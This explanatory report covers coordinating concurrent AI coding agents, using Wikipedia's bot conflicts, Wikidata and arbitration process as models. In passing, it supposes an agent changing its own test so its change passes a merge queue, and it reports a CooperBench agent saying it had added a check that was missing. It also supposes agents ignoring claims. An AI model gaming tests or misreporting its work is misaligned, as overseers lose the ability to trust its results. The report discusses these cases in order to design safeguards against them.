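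Teams can also require a particular reviewer for particular files. The person responsible for the sorting code would have to approve both the request to sort from A to Z and the request to sort from Z to A, and would probably notice the contradiction. This fails if the reviewer is another agent run by the same operator, since one person could start one agent to write a change and another to approve it. The approval should come from a different operator, and it should lapse if the agent changes its code afterwards.

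Agents could easily recreate Russian Wikipedia's review backlog by opening pull requests faster than people can read them. A locked main branch also favours whoever likes the existing code, much as full protection favours one side of an edit war. A reviewer who wants to keep the code as it is can block a change by not answering.

### A merge queue, step by step

A reviewer reads one change at a time and may not know what else is about to merge. Tests run separately on each branch don't account for those other changes either. A merge queue, which GitHub and other services offer, tests each change together with the changes ahead of it before it reaches the main branch.

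Take the earlier example, in which agent A reverses the list of names and agent B greets the first name on it. A adds a test that "Zoe" now comes first, and B adds a test that the program greets adam. Each branch passes its own tests, and Git merges the two cleanly. The queue then works like this:

1. A joins the queue first and B second.
2. The queue makes a temporary copy of main with A's change and runs all the tests. It makes a second copy with A's change and B's, and tests that too.
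3. The first copy passes, so A's change goes into main.
4. The second copy fails, because the program greets Zoe. The queue removes B's change and reports the failed test.
5. Agent B starts again from the new main. It replaces "the first name on the list" with `min(names, key=str.lower)`, which finds adam in any order, and rejoins the queue. The tests pass and the change merges.

Users never see the wrong greeting, and nobody has to revert anything. If B had joined first, its greeting would have merged and A's change would have failed B's test. The agent that joins second therefore has to adapt, even if the other could have done it more easily.

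The queue caught the problem only because agent B wrote a test for its greeting. It is unclear how often queues would prevent such failures, because nobody has a realistic estimate of the rate of semantic conflicts between agents.

Some teams instead require every branch to contain the latest version of main before it merges. This prevents the same failures but takes more testing, because each merge puts all the other branches out of date. Ten waiting pull requests could need 55 test runs, compared with 20 in a queue in which nothing fails (ten on the separate branches and ten on the combinations). A failure causes more retesting in a queue, since every change behind the failed one has to be tested again without it. If the tests take 20 minutes and run one after another, the queue can merge at most 72 changes a day.

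### Choosing which combinations to check first

A queue tests changes together only when the work is finished. A team that wants an earlier warning can test open pull requests in pairs, but 40 pull requests make 780 pairs. At 20 minutes per pair, testing them all would take 260 hours of computer time. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, tried to predict which pairs to check first.

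The researchers used 715 of the 716 pairs of pull requests from Xu and colleagues' study, including all 167 that had merge conflicts. In 79 of the 167 conflicts (47%), the two pull requests had no changed file in common, so a check for shared files would have missed them. Such conflicts can happen when one branch started from an older version of main than the other. Git then compares everything that differs between the two branches, including changes that other people made in the meantime. Some of these pull requests may have conflicted with main anyway, but the researchers couldn't check this.

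The programs also used data on which files had changed on each branch since the two last shared a version. On repositories new to the programs, checking the top-ranked third of the pairs found 81% of the conflicts with one program and 83% with another.

Ranking pairs of changes by their likelihood of conflict saves little time on ordinary merge conflicts, because Git typically checks a pair in 0.02 seconds. Subramanian and colleagues therefore recommend checking every pair when possible. A ranking would be more useful for choosing which pairs to run slow tests on, but the researchers didn't build or run any of the combined programs. A ranking trained on merge conflicts may miss the pairs that most need those tests, which are the ones that merge cleanly and then fail.

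They also used the histories of 97 repositories to simulate making agents wait before starting work. Starting one pull request at a time removed every overlap between files but increased the total completion time by a median of 167%. Delaying only the work that a program predicted would overlap removed a median of 92% of the overlaps and increased the completion time by 65%. The simulation assumed that every task would take as long as it originally had and that the agents wouldn't react to the delay. Waiting can be worthwhile when two requests concern the same code, as it was for Mediratta and colleagues' agents after a single hand-off, but making every agent wait adds a lot of time.

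### Temporary claims on tasks and files

An agent can also claim work by announcing what it is about to do. Wikipedia editors sometimes put an "in use" notice on a page they are rewriting to ask others to wait, though the notice doesn't stop anyone from editing. Sarkar tested a similar system for agents in *Before the Pull Request*, published in June 2026. His tool, grite, stores the claims and a shared task record inside the Git repository, so it needs no central server.

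Sarkar compared three arrangements, each with 32 simulated agents:

| Result | No coordination | Claims only | Claims and shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of completed work that repeated a finished task | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Conflicting edits to task records | 410 | 138 | 48 |
| Different tasks finished per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |

Claims alone reduced duplicated work only a little. A claim stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent finishes and releases the claim, another can take the task and do it again. In a separate run with heavier competition, agents using only claims repeated finished tasks 180 times, compared with 36 times without coordination. Adding a record of finished tasks reduced the repeats to zero.

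The zero is weak evidence about real coding agents, because Sarkar programmed his simulated ones to skip any task that the record listed as finished. A real agent would first have to recognise that "names sort in the wrong order" and "make the list ignore capitals" describe the same job. Claims on files wouldn't be enough to reveal the overlap. Subramanian and colleagues looked at 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles and found that about 80% had no changed file in common. Sarkar also built the tool he was testing. He plans to repeat the study with language models.

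In grite, a claim expires unless the agent renews it, so an agent that crashes can't hold a task forever. But a slow agent can lose its claim while it is still working. If agent A claims the sorting code for 30 minutes, doesn't renew, and takes 40 minutes to finish, agent B can claim the same code and start changing it during A's last ten minutes of work. The repository could prevent A from overwriting B's work by numbering the claims and accepting changes only from the holder of the newest one.

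Agents can also ignore claims, because claims in grite are only advisory. Sarkar's log can record when this happens, but he hasn't measured how much harm it does. Agents whose instructions conflict with the claim holder's are probably the most likely to ignore a claim, since waiting won't help them finish. A server could reject changes to code that another agent has claimed, but an operator could then block a rival by claiming large parts of the repository. Enforced claims would therefore need limits on how much code each operator can claim and for how long.

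### How far tests can settle what is right

Agents can respect every lock and claim and still produce something false. *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), a review that screened 160 papers on online platforms and groups of AI agents, concludes that without outside verification, a shared knowledge base will fill up with false statements however well the agents follow rules of conduct. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a second cites it, a third will find two sources that agree.

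The review concerns shared knowledge, but the same thing can happen in code. An agent may write in a comment that a function never returns an empty list, and other agents may then build on that claim. Such a claim is easier to check in a repository than in an encyclopedia. Anyone can run the function on a case with no names, whereas someone checking the bridge article has to find the newspaper of 1889.

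A test independently verifies an agent's work only if that agent can't change the test. In step 4 above, agent B could have got through the queue by changing its test to expect "Zoe". A team can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any change to an existing test. But agents also write many of the new tests, and an agent that has misunderstood its request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its test. A reviewer's time is therefore better spent comparing new tests with the original request than checking quotation marks.

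When two operators' tests contradict each other, whichever change merges first will block the other, however many times the second agent rejoins the queue. That is still better than an edit war, because the program stays in one working state and the failed test shows which request is blocking the second change. The second agent could get its change merged only by editing the first operator's test, so editing that test should require the first operator's approval.

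## Removing the shared text that was fought over

Wikipedia dealt with one large source of bot reverts by removing the text that the bots kept changing, whereas locks, queues and claims control who may change shared text and when. Until 2013, each article stored its own list of links to the same article in other languages, and bots kept those lists up to date. Most of these links now come from one shared database, Wikidata.

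### A list of links in every article

Suppose the bridge article exists in English, German, French and Hungarian. Under the old system, each article's text ended with links to the other three, so the four articles stored 12 links. If an editor renamed the English article, bots had to change the link to it in the other three, and if somebody restored the old name, the bots had to change all three back.

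Wikidata has one record for the bridge, which lists the four titles. A rename takes one edit to that record. With n languages, the old system needed n(n − 1) links and the new one needs n. In *Wikidata*, Vrandečić and Krötzsch (2014) give the example of Rome, which had articles in 207 languages:

| Languages | Links stored in the articles | Links stored in one record | Link edits after a rename, old system | Link edits after a rename, new system |
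|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 207 | 42,642 | 207 | 206 | 1 |

By the end of 2012, 66 of Wikipedia's 287 language editions contained more text for these links than for the articles. Maintaining the links also filled page histories with bot edits. The history of the Low German article on Burkina Faso had 75 bot edits and only three human ones, according to a comment on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Install Extension:Interlanguage on en.wikipedia*, a long-running request to store the links centrally.

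Bots couldn't resolve every contradiction. If the English article linked to a German article about the bridge, and the French one linked to a German article about the whole railway line, a person had to decide which was the better match. Another volunteer complained in the same discussion that people had to settle such conflicts by hand and that only a few dared to try.

### Switching off the old system

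Wikidata opened in October 2012. Hungarian Wikipedia began using its links on 14 January 2013, English Wikipedia followed in February, and the remaining editions joined in March.

For a while, both systems ran at once. A link in an article's text overrode the one from Wikidata, as Aude, Mono and Jarry1250 (2013) reported in *Intermittent outages planned, first Wikidata client deployment*. A leftover link could therefore hide a correction made in Wikidata. Hungarian editors still hesitated to delete the old links, because bots that didn't take Wikidata into account might put them back.

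English Wikipedians discussed this in the *Wikidata interwiki RFC* before their own launch. It proposed that bots should not restore links that somebody had removed, and that filters or blocks could stop those that did. Volunteers would first try to contact the bots' operators before the launch. It also proposed that people avoid edits that only removed links, since these would add more than four million edits without changing what readers saw.

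Adam Shoreland, who worked for the charity Wikimedia Deutschland, proposed using his bot Addbot for the clean-up. It would delete links from each article if they were already stored in Wikidata. He applied to the Bot Approvals Group on 14 February 2013, and the group approved the task within two days. According to Geiger and Halfaker, he also got approval from other language editions and set up a public page showing where and when the bot would run. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits that other bots had made to English Wikipedia.

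Other bots soon joined in. When the operator of one applied for approval in April, a commenter on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18* (2013) asked how it would handle edit conflicts with the bots already at work, but expected no trouble if it only removed links. If two bots try to delete the same link, the second has nothing left to do, and the result is the same whichever gets there first. The clean-up removed more than 240 million links from Wikipedia.

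### What the revert counts can show

Bots reverted each other 13,512 times in English Wikipedia's articles in 2010, 99,694 times in 2013 and 13,245 times in 2016. The 2013 peak includes the clean-up itself, so the drop of almost 90% by 2016 overstates how many reverts Wikidata eliminated. The 2016 figure is only 2% lower than in 2010, so the English totals alone are weak evidence that anything ended.

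Chinese Wikipedia's figures are more convincing. Reverts between bots in its articles fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 675 in 2015 and 196 in 2016. The 2013 peak probably includes clean-up too, but 196 is very low for a whole year. Geiger and Halfaker found that about 89% of all bot reverts in Chinese articles involved work on language links, compared with 49% in English ones. Another 45% of the English reverts were repairs to redirects, which Wikidata didn't replace.

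Addbot's total is also hard to reconcile with the yearly figures, because 146,614 reverts in 20 days is more than the 99,694 counted for all of 2013. Geiger and Halfaker don't explain the difference, but the yearly figures cover only articles, and Addbot's total may include other pages, such as categories. We therefore can't work out how much of the peak was clean-up by subtracting one from the other.

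The best reason to think these reverts ended is that bots can't revert each other's changes to a list that no longer exists. Editors can still add a link to an article by hand, but they rarely need to. Most of the link reverts were routine maintenance, so the main benefit of the change was probably less repeated work, though it also removed any real conflicts among them.

### Whether the conflict moved to Wikidata

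Some of the disagreements may have moved to Wikidata along with the links. Two bots that match an English article to different German ones can still revert each other there. Tsvetkova and colleagues left this question for later research. There was room for conflict, because by 2014 Wikidata was receiving about half a million edits a day, roughly 90% of them from bots.

Farda-Sarbas, Nest and Müller-Birn (2019) studied Wikidata's own approval process for bots by collecting operators' requests for permission. Those requests describe what each bot was supposed to do, so they can't show whether the bots later reverted each other. A better test would be to search Wikidata's edit history for pairs of bots that repeatedly reversed each other's changes to the same link.

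Even if such conflicts continue, they should be easier to find, since each one now takes place in a single record instead of up to 207 articles. But a wrong edit to that record affects every language at once.

Wikidata also stores facts such as populations, and its designers allowed conflicting values instead of trying to make everyone agree. Vrandečić and Krötzsch point out that Wikipedia's articles gave several populations for Rome. Wikidata can hold all of them, each with its date and source, and editors can mark one as preferred. A record for the bridge could likewise give both 1887 and 1889 as the opening year, so neither editor would have to delete the other's date.

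### Storing things once in a repository

Programs contain duplicated facts too. Suppose a shop's website, invoices and phone app each have a separate copy of the sales tax rate. When the rate changes from 20% to 21%, one agent may update the website and another the app, leaving the invoices wrong. If all three read the rate from one settings file, a single edit is enough. Two agents with different instructions about the rate will then change the same line and get a merge conflict, which is better than a program that charges two rates.

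Files that software can generate are another source of needless conflict. For example, if a repository contains an alphabetical index of all its functions, two agents that add unrelated functions may both have to edit the same part of the index. The team can avoid this by leaving the index out of the repository and having a program build it from the code when needed. If the index has to stay, only that program should write to it.

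Formatting is similar. The quotation marks that caused merge conflicts between Mediratta and colleagues' agents don't matter to anyone's request. A formatter, a program that rewrites code in a fixed style, can run on every change before it merges, so that one agent's single quotes and another's double quotes come out the same. A shared formatter would have ended the dispute between Mathbot and FrescoBot on the first day. Everyone has to use the same version and settings, or the formatters may undo each other's changes.

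Moving to a single source takes some care, as it did on Wikipedia. If an old script still writes the tax rate into the invoice code, it will restore the deleted copy. The team should stop the script before deleting the copy, and have the server reject any change that adds it again.

### Smaller files and the same bad idea

Dividing a program into smaller files can also keep agents apart. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, give a formula for the chance that at least two of N agents pick the same file when each chooses at random from K files:

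p = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If two agents each edit one of five files at random, the chance that they pick the same file is 20%. Splitting the same code into 20 files lowers that chance to 5%. With four agents, the same split lowers the chance that at least two pick the same file from 81% to 27%. Smaller files don't prevent semantic conflicts, however.

Cho and Lee note that the real risk is higher because agents working on the same task don't choose at random. In an early version of an experiment by Anthropic, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". Thirty human programmers would be unlikely to do that. If agents are this likely to choose the same name, they may well choose the same file too, even when there are many files to choose from.

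A team can avoid relying on chance by giving each file an owner, who makes all the changes to it. Unlike a temporary claim, ownership doesn't end when the agent finishes a task. Other agents have to ask the owner for changes, so a file that every agent needs changed can become a bottleneck.

### Swarms that built a game

In the full experiment, Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a repository. Each run lasted 12 hours. The researchers compared five Claude models by the share of pull requests that had merged by the end and by how much the agents shared files.

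They measured sharing by averaging the proportion of each of an agent's files that other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that never shares a file scores zero. Suppose an agent wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another 100-line file. Others wrote 10% of the first and 90% of the second, so its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

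The merged share fell as the groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents running these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. The agents worked on the same files, and many abandoned their pull requests after running into conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but they did so by hardly sharing files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merged share with relatively high sharing, though the caption to Anthropic's chart describes sharing as low for every model.

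Assigning roles made little difference. Some groups were told to form teams, some were told which teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing, and some had one agent as chief executive handing out work. All three setups produced bad games that didn't run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Agents that each keep to their own files can merge everything and still produce a poor game, so merged pull requests alone aren't enough to judge coordination.

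### Merged text without a common plan

Some software lets agents type in the same file at once and merges their edits character by character. This guarantees that no agent's typing gets lost and that every agent ends up with the same file, but Cho and Lee write that agents with only this kind of merging "converge on bytes but not on intent." Suppose one agent adds a function `sort_names(names)` while another adds `sort_names(names, reverse)`, and both survive the merge. Python uses whichever comes later in the file. If that is the version with `reverse`, the first agent's code fails because it doesn't supply that argument.

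Their system, AgentRoom, adds a way for agents to claim files, post messages and see what the others are doing. They tested it by having Sonnet 4.6 agents build a financial ledger of at least 15 files, usually with a limit of ten minutes. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working in sequence on analysis, design and coding | 0.333 | 6 |
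| Two agents with separate copies, combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in a shared folder | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with claims and messages (AgentRoom) | 0.669 | 14 |

Two agents with separate copies did worse than one agent alone. When both wrote a `server.ts` file, the later version replaced the earlier one without warning. Git would have reported a conflict, so this comparison understates how well separate branches would work.

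The claims and messages seem to have helped, but with so few runs, the rise from 0.588 to 0.669 could be chance. Part of AgentRoom's advantage over a single agent was unrelated to conflict. Across four tasks and three models, single agents stopped after writing little more than a stub in 40 of 131 runs, compared with 5 of 94 for pairs using AgentRoom. With more agents, the average score fell, to 0.553 with three and 0.489 with four. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two models that coordinated worst in Anthropic's experiment, so newer models may need less help.

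How agents make their claims may also matter. On another task, two agents announced their claims in chat at the same time, neither noticed the overlap, and the run failed. AgentRoom's software rejects a second claim on the same file. All seven runs with it succeeded, but only two runs used chat.

AgentRoom lets agents edit files they haven't claimed, which was sometimes useful. Runs in which agents changed at least one unclaimed file scored 0.67 on average, and the others scored 0.58. In two of six runs that Cho and Lee examined closely, an agent fixed a bug in its teammate's code. A strict rule of one owner per file would have prevented those fixes, so other agents should at least be able to propose a fix for the owner to accept.

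These agents were all working towards the same program. Ownership helps less when operators disagree about what the program should be. In Anthropic's migration test, making the Rust agent the owner of the backend would have stopped the other two from editing it, but also decided the dispute in favour of Rust before anyone had asked which language the service needed.

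## From discussion to arbitration

When two Wikipedia editors disagree, they are supposed to talk first. If that fails, they can bring in more people, one step at a time. Most of the early steps produce only advice or a summary of what editors think. The last step is the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel whose decisions are binding.

### One dispute, step by step

Suppose the two editors of the bridge article stop reverting each other and argue on its talk page instead. Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy requires this before almost any later step, and the editors must show that they really discussed the matter.

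If two editors are still stuck, they can ask for a third opinion. A volunteer reads both arguments and gives a view, which neither editor has to accept. *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (Hoffman and Mehra, 2009) mentions a request about whether the article on the restaurant chain KFC should link to the film *Kentucky Fried Movie*.

For a more complicated dispute, the editors can go to the dispute resolution noticeboard, where a volunteer guides the discussion. The noticeboard takes only disputes about content that the editors have already discussed at length, according to its FAQ. The editors can also put the question to everybody in a request for comment, which normally runs for 30 days. Any editor who took no part can then close it by summarizing what the participants agreed.

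Complaints about behaviour go to administrators, and the worst of them end up with the Committee.

| Step | Subject | Who decides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk page | Content | The editors in the dispute | Only if they agree |
| Third opinion | Content | The same editors, after hearing one outsider | No |
| Noticeboard | Content | The same editors, with a volunteer guiding them | No |
| Request for comment | Content or policy | Everyone who comments | It carries no penalty, but editors who keep reverting against the result risk a block |
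| Complaint to administrators | Conduct | Administrators | Yes, but the editor can appeal |
| Arbitration | Conduct | The Arbitration Committee | Yes |

Wikipedia used to offer formal mediation as well. Jimmy Wales settled all major disputes until late 2003, when he handed the job to a Mediation Committee and the Arbitration Committee, according to The Signpost (2012). A mediator helped editors agree on content but couldn't impose a decision. Everybody had to consent, and anyone could end the mediation by leaving. Hoffman and Mehra wrote that mediation therefore did little for the most contentious disputes. Editors closed the Mediation Committee in 2018, so disputes about content no longer have a formal last step.

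### Why arbitrators judge conduct

Charles Darwin and Abraham Lincoln were both born on 12 February 1809, and editors disagreed about whether Darwin's article should mention it. They held two polls, asked for outside comments, requested mediation and then went to arbitration, where they submitted more than 30,000 words of evidence. The arbitrators banned two editors from Wikipedia for a month for failing to cooperate, and barred one of them from articles about either man. They didn't decide whether the shared birthday belonged in the article.

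Mark Pellegrini, an arbitrator at the time, told Hoffman and Mehra that the Committee punished bad behaviour and left article content to the community. Hoffman and Mehra think rulings on content would take away people's motivation to keep improving articles. Fifteen volunteers would also struggle to rule on every subject in an encyclopedia, whereas they can judge behaviour from page histories. Under this approach, though, a polite editor can keep adding bad material. One editor complained that Wikipedia seemed to enforce its policies on conduct but not those on content.

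A 2023 case shows how hard it can be to separate conduct from content. The historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein had accused a group of editors of distorting the history of the Holocaust in Poland. The Committee confirmed that misrepresenting sources is a matter of conduct, tightened existing limits on which sources editors could use, and banned three editors from the topic. But establishing that an editor has misrepresented a book requires reading the book, which comes close to judging the article's content.

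### How a case runs

Anyone can request a case, but the Committee normally expects the community to have tried to settle the dispute first, according to Wikipedia's guide to arbitration. In 2009, it took a case if a majority of arbitrators agreed or if at least four more voted for it than against. The parties and other editors then post statements and evidence, and suggest findings on a "workshop" page. The arbitrators aren't bound by earlier decisions, and they vote separately on each finding and each remedy for each person. Their decision sets out the principles they applied, what each party did, the remedies and how administrators should enforce them.

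The mildest remedies are warnings and admonishments. The Committee can also forbid two editors to interact, ban an editor from a topic or from the whole site, and take away an administrator's powers. In contentious topics, it gives administrators extra powers, such as imposing the one-revert rule, so that they can deal with trouble without a new case. Requests to use these powers go to a separate noticeboard.

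The Committee also deals with people who run bots. Magioladitis, for example, used a bot called Yobot to help him make tiny fixes to a vast number of articles. According to *Canceling Disputes* (Grisel, 2023), eighteen otherwise uninvolved editors posted statements for or against him. Many gave opinions they already held of him, praising his hard work or his civility. In 2017, the Committee barred him from making semi-automated edits with no visible effect on the page. The restriction applied to him rather than to a particular program, so he couldn't get around it by writing another bot.

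### Who gets banned

Hoffman and Mehra studied 268 of the Committee's decisions from January 2005 to September 2007. The arbitrators found abusive, disruptive or otherwise antisocial behaviour in 65% of the cases, and edit warring or similar refusals to seek agreement in 47%. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the chance of each remedy in a typical case, which could produce more than one:

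| Remedy | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Caution or probation | 63% |
| Ban from an article | 43% |
| Ban from a whole subject | 23% |
| Ban from Wikipedia | 16% |

The chance of a site ban fell to 6% when the only offence was breaking editing rules, such as the rule on neutrality. It rose to 38% when the arbitrators found both antisocial behaviour and impersonation, which includes using secret extra accounts. Hoffman and Mehra concluded that the Committee tries to keep people who edit badly but want to contribute, and to remove those who make Wikipedia unbearable for others. Their model can't test whether the findings were fair, because the same arbitrators wrote the findings and chose the remedies.

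Grisel suspected that the Committee treated well-connected editors more leniently. He examined all 524 cases it decided between February 2004 and July 2020, and interviewed 28 Wikipedians, including arbitrators and people they had sanctioned. He estimated how well connected each editor was from their number of edits to pages about Wikipedia's rules and governance. Editors with more of these edits tended to receive milder sanctions, leaving aside simple warnings and the removal of administrators' powers.

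Mainly because of his interviews, Grisel preferred the explanation that experienced editors have friends who speak up for them, though he points out that they may simply know the rules better and break them less seriously. A former arbitrator told him that the Committee found it very hard to resist if enough people pushed for a result. A sanctioned editor said that when ten people are in dispute with one, the easiest way to calm things down is to punish the one.

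Some arbitrators defended this leniency, saying that a long record of good work is a reason to assume good intentions. One said he didn't care about the politics, though he admitted that the Committee gives longtime contributors more leeway. The Committee readily takes powers away from administrators, who tend to be well connected, but rarely stops them from editing.

The interviews make favouritism plausible, but some of the people alleging it had lost their cases. The edit counts may also exaggerate the pattern. If they include edits made after each case, banned editors would have lower counts partly because they could no longer edit.

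Standing may matter even before a case opens. *Conflict and Control*, a study of 1,483 cases proposed from 2004 to 2023, found that the Committee's decision to accept a case was associated with the filer's standing. Here too, the explanation may just be that experienced editors write better requests.

### Cases closed and conflicts ended

The Committee handles far fewer cases than it used to. Hoffman and Mehra collected 283 cases over 32 months, or about 106 a year. Molly White, who was an arbitrator in 2015, wrote that the Committee had heard 11 to 16 a year over roughly the previous five years. It heard four new cases in 2017.

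This doesn't mean editors were fighting less. Ira Matetsky, then the longest-serving arbitrator, suggested in 2018 that the Committee had become more selective and that its past decisions had come to serve as a body of law. Administrators were also using powers the Committee had given them to handle many disputes in contentious topics. Another arbitrator, Steve Dunlop, told Hoffman and Mehra that growth in the lower steps had allowed Wikipedia to expand without many more arbitration cases.

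Neither Hoffman and Mehra nor Grisel measured whether edit warring fell after a decision. A before-and-after comparison would be as misleading here as it is for page protection. A banned editor's reverts also stop automatically. A better test would compare cases the Committee narrowly accepted with cases it narrowly declined, and count later mutual reverts on the same articles among the editors who remained.

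Im, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied about 7,000 requests for comment from 2011 to 2017, according to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*. An uninvolved editor formally closed about 57%, and participants settled roughly another 10% informally. The remaining third expired without a resolution. The researchers also interviewed ten editors who often closed requests. Common problems were vague or biased opening questions, long quarrels that nobody wanted to read, and topics too obscure to attract outsiders.

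Editors may have lost interest in a stale request rather than continued the conflict, and some may not have accepted the result of a closed one. The researchers trained a program to predict within a week whether a request would be resolved, using features such as the number of participants, their experience and how aggressive their comments were. It was right 75% of the time, compared with about 67% for always predicting success on the full collection. The program could therefore give useful warnings but would miss many failures.

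Escalating a dispute can take a great deal of time. Hoffman and Mehra estimate that the dispute about Darwin's birthday took thousands of volunteer hours, and even the disagreement over Mathbot's links, which never reached arbitration, lasted two months. Grisel writes that disputes typically go on for months or years before they reach the Committee. A former arbitrator said that almost nobody came out of the process better off. Another arbitrator defended it, partly cynically, on the grounds that a case at least keeps the shouting on one page, away from the rest of the encyclopedia.

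### Agents that agree and then don't follow through

Coding agents can discuss a conflict in seconds, but the discussion often fails to change what they do. *CooperBench* tested this with 652 pairs of features from 12 open-source projects. The two agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. Every pair was compatible, and the researchers had written a joint solution to prove it.

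Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features. Unread messages, which were common in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, can't explain the failures here, because the software put each message into the recipient's next prompt. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. This reduced merge conflicts, but they succeeded about as often as pairs that couldn't communicate.

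The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** One agent explained its plan, but the other carried on as if that work wouldn't happen. In one run, each agent announced where it would edit, and the first still wrote its code as though the second's wouldn't exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing after the merge.
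- **Communication (26%):** The agents never exchanged the information they needed. One asked which of two approaches the other preferred and got no answer.

In 37 of the 50 runs, then, the problem was an agent ignoring a plan or breaking a promise. Better messages alone might not have helped much. The percentages are rough because they come from a small sample and the researchers' judgement, and the models date from 2025.

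Merge conflicts were less common when agents shared specific plans early. They occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first message, and in 51.5% of other runs. But agents can agree on who edits which lines and still disagree about what the code should do. In one failed run, the agents agreed on exactly where each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use.

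Wikipedia's editors would soon notice a broken promise because they all see the same article. The agents in *CooperBench* couldn't see each other's copies of the code, so broken promises stayed hidden until the merge.

### Checking promises automatically

Software can check some of these promises before the merge. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents record useful discoveries and agreements in a fixed format, and the software that runs the agents acts on those records. The agents can't send each other ordinary messages.

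Suppose agent A will write a sorting function and agent B will use it. A records that the function will be `sort_names(names, reverse)`. The software creates an empty placeholder with that name and those arguments, so B can start work immediately. When A submits its code, the software compares it with the record and rejects it if `reverse` is missing. If A changes the agreement, B can't finish until it has read the new version. These checks directly address the second cause in *CooperBench*. They address only part of the first, because B has to read A's revised plan but may still fail to adapt to it.

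Xue and colleagues tested the system with five models on three collections of tasks, in which agents build a whole program from a written description. The multi-agent teams each had three agents doing the coding. These are the average shares of tests passed (the second and third are worked out from the percentage gains they report):

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.471 |
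| Team with ordinary messages | about 0.41 |
| Team with separate copies and a manager who merges them | about 0.48 |
| Team using AECP | 0.521 |

AECP scored 28.2% higher than the team using ordinary messages and took 16.5% less time. These gains can't all be credited to the recorded agreements, because AECP also passed each agent's discoveries to others working on the same code. But the checks did find real mismatches. With Claude Opus 4.6 on one collection of 104 tasks, the software flagged at least one broken agreement in 54% of the tasks.

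The advantage over a single agent was smaller, and AECP used 46% more tokens on average. With Opus 4.8, a single agent scored 0.71 on one collection and 0.65 on another, while AECP scored 0.70 and 0.68. A team that doesn't need several agents may do just as well with one.

The checks also cover only a function's form. The software doesn't run the code, so it would accept a `sort_names` that takes the `reverse` argument and ignores it. And all the agents were working from one plan for one program. If one operator wants names sorted from A to Z and another wants Z to A, their versions can have the same name and arguments, and either would pass the check.

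### An escalation path for a repository

For conflicts like that one, a repository needs a route from the agents to a person who can decide. Wikipedia's ladder is a useful model for the early steps. But a company's repository usually has somebody with the authority to decide what the program should do, so the last step can settle the content as well as the conduct. Here is how it might work for the two sorting requests:

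1. **Pause both changes.** When one agent tries to undo the other's change, the server holds both and keeps the version from before the dispute. The agents can work on something else in the meantime.
2. **State the two instructions.** The server copies each operator's request word for word onto a shared page. An agent's summary could be as slanted as the biased questions that stalled some requests for comment.
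3. **Look for a joint design.** One agent receives both requests and both sets of tests, with a limit of perhaps an hour. It might add a setting that lets each user choose the order.
4. **Refer what is left to a person.** If a setting won't do, the agent writes out the options in full so that somebody can pick one. The code owner decides technical questions, such as where the setting belongs. The two operators decide which order they want, and if they can't agree, the person responsible for the product does.
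5. **Record the decision.** The team adds a test for the chosen order and a link to the reasons, so that an agent started next month doesn't reopen the argument.

Step 3 uses one agent because, in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment with Opus 4.8, a single agent given both requests did slightly better and cost much less than two agents that knew both requests and could talk to each other. But every pair of requests in that experiment had a joint solution, so a real team should expect to reach step 4 more often.

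Step 4 needs a named person and a deadline, or disputes will go unresolved, as a third of requests for comment did. One working day might be reasonable for a dispute about a sorting order. If the named person doesn't answer in time, the question should go to their manager, while the old version stays in place.

### AI arbiters

Having another agent decide would be faster. Anthropic tried this in an experiment where 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was real and new. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, and those running Opus 4.8 found 41. Anthropic doesn't report how often the arbiter was wrong, so the totals don't show that it judged well.

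The arbiter also had a fairly suitable job, because it is often possible to test whether a flaw is real by trying to exploit it, and a list of known flaws shows whether it is new. An AI arbiter could reasonably decide whether two requests conflict or whether a proposed design satisfies both, but someone with authority over both people should choose between their wishes.

Using the same model for the arbiter and the disputing agents adds another risk, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If two agents have both misread a function, the arbiter may misread it too and approve their agreement.

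Adding more arbiters helps only if their errors differ. Suppose each of three arbiters is wrong 20% of the time. The majority will be wrong about 10% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Using different models should help, although they may still share some errors.

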